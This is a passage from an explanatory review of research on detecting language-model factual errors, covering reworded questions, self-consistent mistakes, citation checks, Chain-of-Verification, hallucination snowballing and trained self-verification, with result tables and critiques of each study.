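Rewording raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 74.2% to 81.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions often combine facts from two articles, and from 70.5% to 77.2% on Natural Questions. GPT-4 improved by similar amounts. These gains are larger than those from rebuilding the question, but each test had only 250 examples. The researchers also used a setting that makes answers vary more for the repeated question than for the reworded ones, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

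The improvements were much larger on two sets of yes/no questions. The figure rose from 65.9% to 99.4% on questions about whether a number is prime, and from 56.1% to 99.7% on questions about whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college. But the right answer was always "yes" in the first set and always "no" in the second, so a model that tended to answer the new wordings that way would have done very well. The first set also tests arithmetic more than recall.

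Rewording a question can reveal a doubtful answer if wrong answers change more often than right ones when the wording changes. The new wording doesn't need to be more accurate, so this check could work even though rewording made no significant difference to how many facts models recalled in the WikiProfile test. If the answer changes, the user still has to decide which version to believe.

### When a model keeps making the same mistake

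Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called a mistake self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in 15 further attempts. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. Repeating a question may therefore miss a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes.

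The researchers then tested several detection methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. The table shows how often each method ranked a mistake as more suspicious than a correct answer.

| Method | Mistakes that vary | Self-consistent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between answers | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| P(True) | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Probe trained on the same kind of question | 86–96% | 75–86% |

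The collapse in the first row follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent mistakes, since they don't vary. The second row is more informative. P(True), a form of the direct question, did better than variation on these mistakes in nearly every test. Asking a model whether an answer is right can therefore reveal uncertainty that doesn't show up when it answers again, though not reliably.

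Ganesh and Shokri (2026) similarly conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection methods measure consistency, not correctness. They also found more than 50% inconsistency between prompts on tests such as Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, so an answer that seems stable in one wording may not be stable in another.

Agreement is still useful evidence when a model's typical mistake is an invention. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations from ten models without search, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and looked them up in three databases. Of the citations that a model gave in at least two of three runs, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. The second figure is probably too low, since eight of 75 citations the lookup had classed as invented turned out to be real. The models also favoured famous papers,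 which are easier to repeat and more likely to be real. Naser repeated the original request and didn't ask about authors, so the result supports checking for agreement in general more than it supports asking an indirect question.

### Citations from current models

Newer models invent fewer references, at least in some fields. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the details of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without search. The share of references that closely matched a real publication rose from 78.3% at low reasoning effort to 84.8% at high effort, where about 7% had no plausible match. The task was different from the one in 2023, so these figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's.

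At high effort, the summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning mentioned checking references more often. But at either effort level, papers whose summaries described more checking didn't consistently get more real references. This is only weak evidence about whether the checks worked, because the summaries may leave out much of what the model did.

Other models are far less dependable. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that individual models fabricated between 10.2% and 98.4% of their references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate but answered only about half the time.

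When a model invents titles less often, a larger share of the titles that fail the check are real. With the 50% cutoff used above, about 27% of the GPT-4 titles that failed the author check would be real. If a newer model invented only 10% of its titles and the check worked equally well, that share would be about 75%.

The direct question now works much better than it did for ChatGPT. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked 12 models without search access whether bibliography entries were valid. The table shows results for five of the models on 1,119 entries.

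| Model | False entries flagged | Valid entries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |

These models had an easier task than ChatGPT in some ways, since they judged single references instead of whole articles. Most of the false entries were also altered versions of real ones rather than the models' own inventions, which might have been harder for them to reject. Rewording the prompt changed the share of valid entries a model flagged by 10 to 37 percentage points.

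A model's failure to recognize a recent paper is still poor evidence that the citation is invalid. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of valid entries for papers from 2024 and 2025. The two Claude models, which had more recent training data, did about as well on these papers as on older ones.

The early finding that agreement is informative has held up, but the best models no longer fail completely on the direct question, as ChatGPT did. None of these newer studies tried asking for the authors, so it is unclear whether doing so would still add anything. It might help with one of the errors that were hardest for nearly every model in Kim and colleagues' test, a real title with another paper's authors. A model may miss the swap because it never stored the right authors, or because it doesn't recall them when given a plausible list. Asking who wrote the paper, without showing the list, would help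 distinguish these two causes.

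## Checking list items one at a time: Chain-of-Verification

Chain-of-Verification also relies on asking for a fact again with the earlier answer out of sight. A model corrects its own draft by answering separate questions about it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model list people born in a given city. Only about 17% of the names were right, but the model answered about 70% of separate questions about those people correctly. Answering the separate questions also requires recall, though under better conditions than producing the list, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that checking is easier than recalling.

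### Three politicians from Boston

The method has four steps, and the same model carries out all of them:

1. It writes a draft answer.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer that takes the new answers into account.

One of the list questions is "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Suppose the draft names Samuel Adams, Michael Bloomberg and John F. Kennedy Jr. The model then generates and answers a question about where each of them was born. If it answers "Boston" for Adams and Bloomberg and "Washington" for Kennedy, it leaves Kennedy off the final list. ChatGPT gave these answers for Bloomberg and Kennedy in the paper's examples. It had also put Bloomberg on a list of politicians born in New York, where he was mayor, although it gave the correct birthplace when asked directly.

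The check catches only errors that its questions cover. Kennedy was a magazine publisher who never held office, but asking where he was born can't reveal that he doesn't belong on a list of politicians.

Dhuliawala and colleagues used 56 questions of this kind and compared the names with Wikidata. They also used 55 harder questions based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films and orchids found only in Vietnam. The model was Llama 65B, a base model, with a few worked examples in the prompt. They tried three versions of the third step:

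- **Joint:** the model writes the questions and their answers in one go, with the draft in view.
- **Two-step:** the model answers all the questions in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft.
- **Factored:** the model answers each question in a prompt of its own.

The table shows the average number of right and wrong names per birthplace list, and the precision, which is the share of listed names that are right.

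| Version | Right names | Wrong names | Precision, birthplace lists | Precision, harder lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% | 12% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% | 15% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% | 21% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% | 22% |

Precision on the birthplace lists doubled, but the final lists had about a third fewer correct names. Over all 56 questions, the drafts contained about 33 correct and 165 wrong names, and the two-step lists contained about 21 correct and 38 wrong. With totals this small, the difference of about six wrong names between the two-step and factored versions doesn't show that either is better.

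The gain of 19 percentage points is far larger than any Song and colleagues found when they filtered trivia answers. Some of it may come from the lists shrinking from an average of 3.5 names to about one. If a model tends to list the names most likely to be correct first, cutting off the end of each list would also raise precision. Dhuliawala and colleagues report testing this kind of shortening only on biographies, where it raised the score of another model's text, from Llama 2 70B, by 1.4 points.

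On questions with several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and when, the factored version raised precision from 40% to 50%. The model also gave a larger share of the correct answers, up from 38% to 46%. In this test the method added right answers that the draft had missed, so shorter output can't explain the whole benefit.

Reasoning at length before answering didn't help the way specific questions did. When the researchers told Llama 2 70B to think step by step about the birthplace lists, the average number of correct names per list rose slightly, from 0.55 to 0.75, but the number of wrong names rose from 3.93 to 8.92.

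### Why the separate questions are easier

If the prompt includes a draft that wrongly lists Bloomberg among people born in New York, the model may copy the mistake when asked where he was born. Leaving the draft out of the prompt prevents this. The model also needs to recall only one fact at a time, whereas to write a list it must find several people who all meet the same conditions.

The separate question also follows the order in which texts usually state the fact, with the person before the birthplace, as in "Michael Bloomberg was born in Boston". The list question reverses that order and is subject to the reversal curse.

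Comparing the versions shows roughly how much each change contributes. The joint version asks about one person at a time, starting from the name, but leaves the draft in the model's context. It raised precision on the birthplace lists from 17% to 29%, and removing the draft added seven percentage points. On the harder lists, the joint version gained only three points and removing the draft added six. Giving each question its own prompt made little further difference on either set.

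In all three versions, the model answers an open question and never has to say whether a claim is true. The draft supplies the name in the question, and the model recalls the birthplace. Comparing "Boston" with "New York" then requires no knowledge of Bloomberg. The 17% and the 70% both measure recall, so the difference between them doesn't show that judging a fact is easier than recalling it.

The 70% is also not a rate of correct verdicts. A checker that rejected every name in the drafts would have been correct on 83% of them, but it would have left the user with an empty list.

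### "Where was he born?" and "Was he born in Boston?"

The same check can be written as a yes/no question, which asks the model to judge an answer instead of recalling one. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open and yes/no questions on the harder lists, putting each question in its own prompt. Precision was 22% with open questions, 19% with yes/no questions written by the model, and 16% with a fixed yes/no question that asked whether an item answered the original question. The draft's precision was 12%, so the yes/no answers did contain some information.

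The advantage of open questions is small. The final lists had only about two items each, so a difference of three percentage points is three or four items across all 55 questions. When the model could see the draft, its open and yes/no questions did equally well, at 15%.

Two conversations with ChatGPT suggest why yes/no questions might produce less accurate answers. When asked for the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida's date of birth, it correctly answered 29 July 1957, but when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it answered yes. It also answered yes when asked whether John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then correctly placed his birth at a hospital in Washington in the same reply.

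The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. But they fit Davidson and colleagues' later finding that most of the newer models they tested were biased towards accepting claims. A yes/no question also puts the draft's claim back into the prompt, which partly defeats the purpose of hiding the draft.

### Senators who went to a different college

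Models can nevertheless reject many of their own false claims when asked about them in yes/no questions. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether any US senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. It answered yes and named John P. Hale, claiming that he had graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended Pennsylvania's law school. In a new session, the researchers asked whether Hale's alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered no and named Bowdoin instead.

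They call this *snowballing*, because an early mistake leads the model to make further false claims to support it. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before writing anything that could help them find the answer, so a model that started with "Yes" then had to name a senator to justify it.

The researchers wrote 500 questions about senators, 500 about whether a number is prime, and 500 about whether a list of flights connects two cities. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, they took the false claim it had used to support that answer and asked the model about it separately. The table shows how often the models rejected these claims. The Llama 2 results come from the version that Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) published a year later. SAC3, the study of reworded questions, later reused the senator and prime number questions.

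| Model | Senators | Prime numbers | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 64% | 37% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 93% | 94% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 87% | 97% |

Of the three tasks, only the senator questions test knowledge of facts. Checking whether 13 divides 9,791 is a calculation, and a model can check a flight route by reading the prompt, which lists all the flights. The paper emphasises averages across the three tasks, 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4, and the 87% overstates GPT-4's success on facts. For ChatGPT on the senator questions, the paper reports 68.6%, but its count of 98 out of 153 gives 64%.

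Even the senator figures may overstate how well the models can check. Every claim in the test was false, so a model that always said "no" would have scored 100%, and the researchers give no comparable figure for true claims. They also asked about each senator's state and college separately, which gave the model two chances to reject the claim. But GPT-4 confirmed that Hale had represented New Hampshire, so it wasn't saying "no" to everything.

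The models could also avoid these mistakes without a separate check. GPT-4 answered 435 of the 500 senator questions incorrectly, and ChatGPT answered 153 incorrectly. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, both answered all 500 correctly. GPT-4 and ChatGPT evidently had enough knowledge to answer correctly, but gave an answer before using it. Llama 2 improved much less, from 265 mistakes to 200.

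This remedy stopped working when the questions became longer. The researchers kept the instruction to think step by step but asked which of three states had ever had senators from a given university. Both GPT models got more than half of these questions wrong, and in most of those cases they could reject their own supporting claims when asked about them separately. Checking one claim at a time may therefore still help when a question combines several facts.

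### When the separate answer repeats the mistake

GPT-4 also wrote that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College, which he never did. When the researchers asked about this separately, it answered yes and added that he had graduated in 1917. Hiding the first answer doesn't help if the model produces the same wrong answer again from memory.

The birthplace lists suggest that this could be common. The following calculation uses figures from Dhuliawala and colleagues but is not theirs. If 17 of 100 names from the drafts are right, and the model recalls 70% of birthplaces correctly for both the right and the wrong names, it confirms 12 of the right names and correctly rejects 58 of the 83 wrong ones. It gives a wrong birthplace for the other 25 wrong names.

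Whether those 25 names stay on the list depends on which wrong city the model gives. If it picks cities at random, nearly all will differ from the city in the original question, so the check will still reject those names and the final list will be almost entirely right. If it always repeats the city in the original question, all 25 names will stay, and precision will be 12 out of 37, or 32%.

The factored version scored 32% and the two-step version 36%, so the method did only slightly better than it would have if every wrong birthplace had repeated the draft's mistake.

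Another possible explanation, besides repeated mistakes, is that the model fails to use its new answers when it writes the final list. Results on biographies provide some evidence of this. After the factored check, 63.7% of the facts in the final biographies were correct. When the model also compared each original fact with the new answer and labelled it consistent or inconsistent, the figure rose to 71.4%, even though the new answers came from the same procedure.

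The biographies written with this extra step had about half as many wrong facts as the drafts (roughly 3.5 each, down from 7.3) and almost as many correct ones (about 8.8, down from 9.3). This is a much better tradeoff than on the birthplace lists.

In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence that the final step matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write text using only the claims it receives. Using this model in a Chain-of-Verification procedure raised precision on a birthplace task from 65.9% to 86.0%. The result shows the value of such a model, but not how much the checks themselves improved the drafts.

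A better final step still can't correct a mistake that the model makes in both answers. Tan and colleagues studied mistakes that a model repeats every time and found that another model often doesn't share them. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B always made the same mistake, Llama 3.1 70B did so only 9.6% of the time. Asking a different model the separate question might therefore catch some of these mistakes, but the check would then draw on another model's knowledge.

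### Later tests without search

Chain-of-Verification helped newer models much less in a chemistry test. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) used it without tools on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The table shows the share of the models' answers that were wrong.

| Fact | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
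| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Crystal symmetry group | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Energy of forming a compound | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The last row includes a correction for minus signs that the scoring program had misread. Polat and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't help because a model can't supply a value it lacks. When they instead checked the answers against a database and gave the model the correct value for each mistake they found, the error rate for molecular formulas fell to about 4%.

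The models made no mistakes with the formulas of the best-known compounds but got 58% wrong for the most recent, as we would expect if facts about the newer compounds were missing or only weakly stored. The kind of question may also explain part of the difference from the birthplace lists. A formula is a single fact, and a question about it normally starts from the compound's name, so asking it again separately changes little except that the draft is no longer in the model's context.

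Direct judgement did better on the formulas than this result might suggest. A leading reasoning model without tools caught 71% of the wrong formulas, and 86% of the formulas it flagged were wrong. But it was judging answers from all four models, whose error rates ranged from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 46% for Qwen3-235B. It may have been able to recall formulas that the weaker models couldn't, so its accuracy isn't evidence that a model can judge a fact it can't recall.

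*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on reasoning tasks, models caught 59% of their wrong solutions when they answered separate questions without seeing the solution, compared with 55% when they used an ordinary critique. They were equally good at accepting correct solutions either way. These tasks don't isolate recall, but the result suggests that the benefit of hiding a draft can be modest.

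Training a model to check itself has produced larger gains, though mainly by teaching it when not to answer. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) used a method called VeriFY to train models to answer a trivia question, ask and answer a related question, answer the original again, and decline to answer if the two attempts disagreed. The table shows the percentages of TriviaQA questions that two models answered right and wrong. They declined to answer the rest.

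| Method | Gemma 2 9B, right | Gemma 2 9B, wrong | Gemma 3 12B, right | Gemma 3 12B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 76.8 | 23.1 |
| Trained to decline questions it had got wrong | 64.3 | 6.9 | 62.4 | 6.4 |
| Same question repeated | 74.0 | 11.3 | 72.8 | 13.7 |
| VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 70.9 | 7.2 |

VeriFY removed more than half of the wrong answers and lost far fewer right ones than training the models simply to decline did. But the number of right answers still fell, so on balance the check didn't bring out facts that the first answer had missed. For Gemma 2, VeriFY was only slightly better than asking the same question several times and declining when the answers disagreed. The kind of checking question made little difference, though reverse questions did slightly worse than reworded ones.

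The training may also have taught each model to decline the kinds of question it tended to get wrong, without making it any better at judging a particular answer. Altinisik and colleagues kept only those examples in which a right first answer had passed the check or a wrong one had failed it, so a model could learn from them which kinds of question it usually got wrong. The researchers had also produced the answers to the related questions separately, but the trained model writes all the steps as one text, so its first answer is already there when it answers the related questions.
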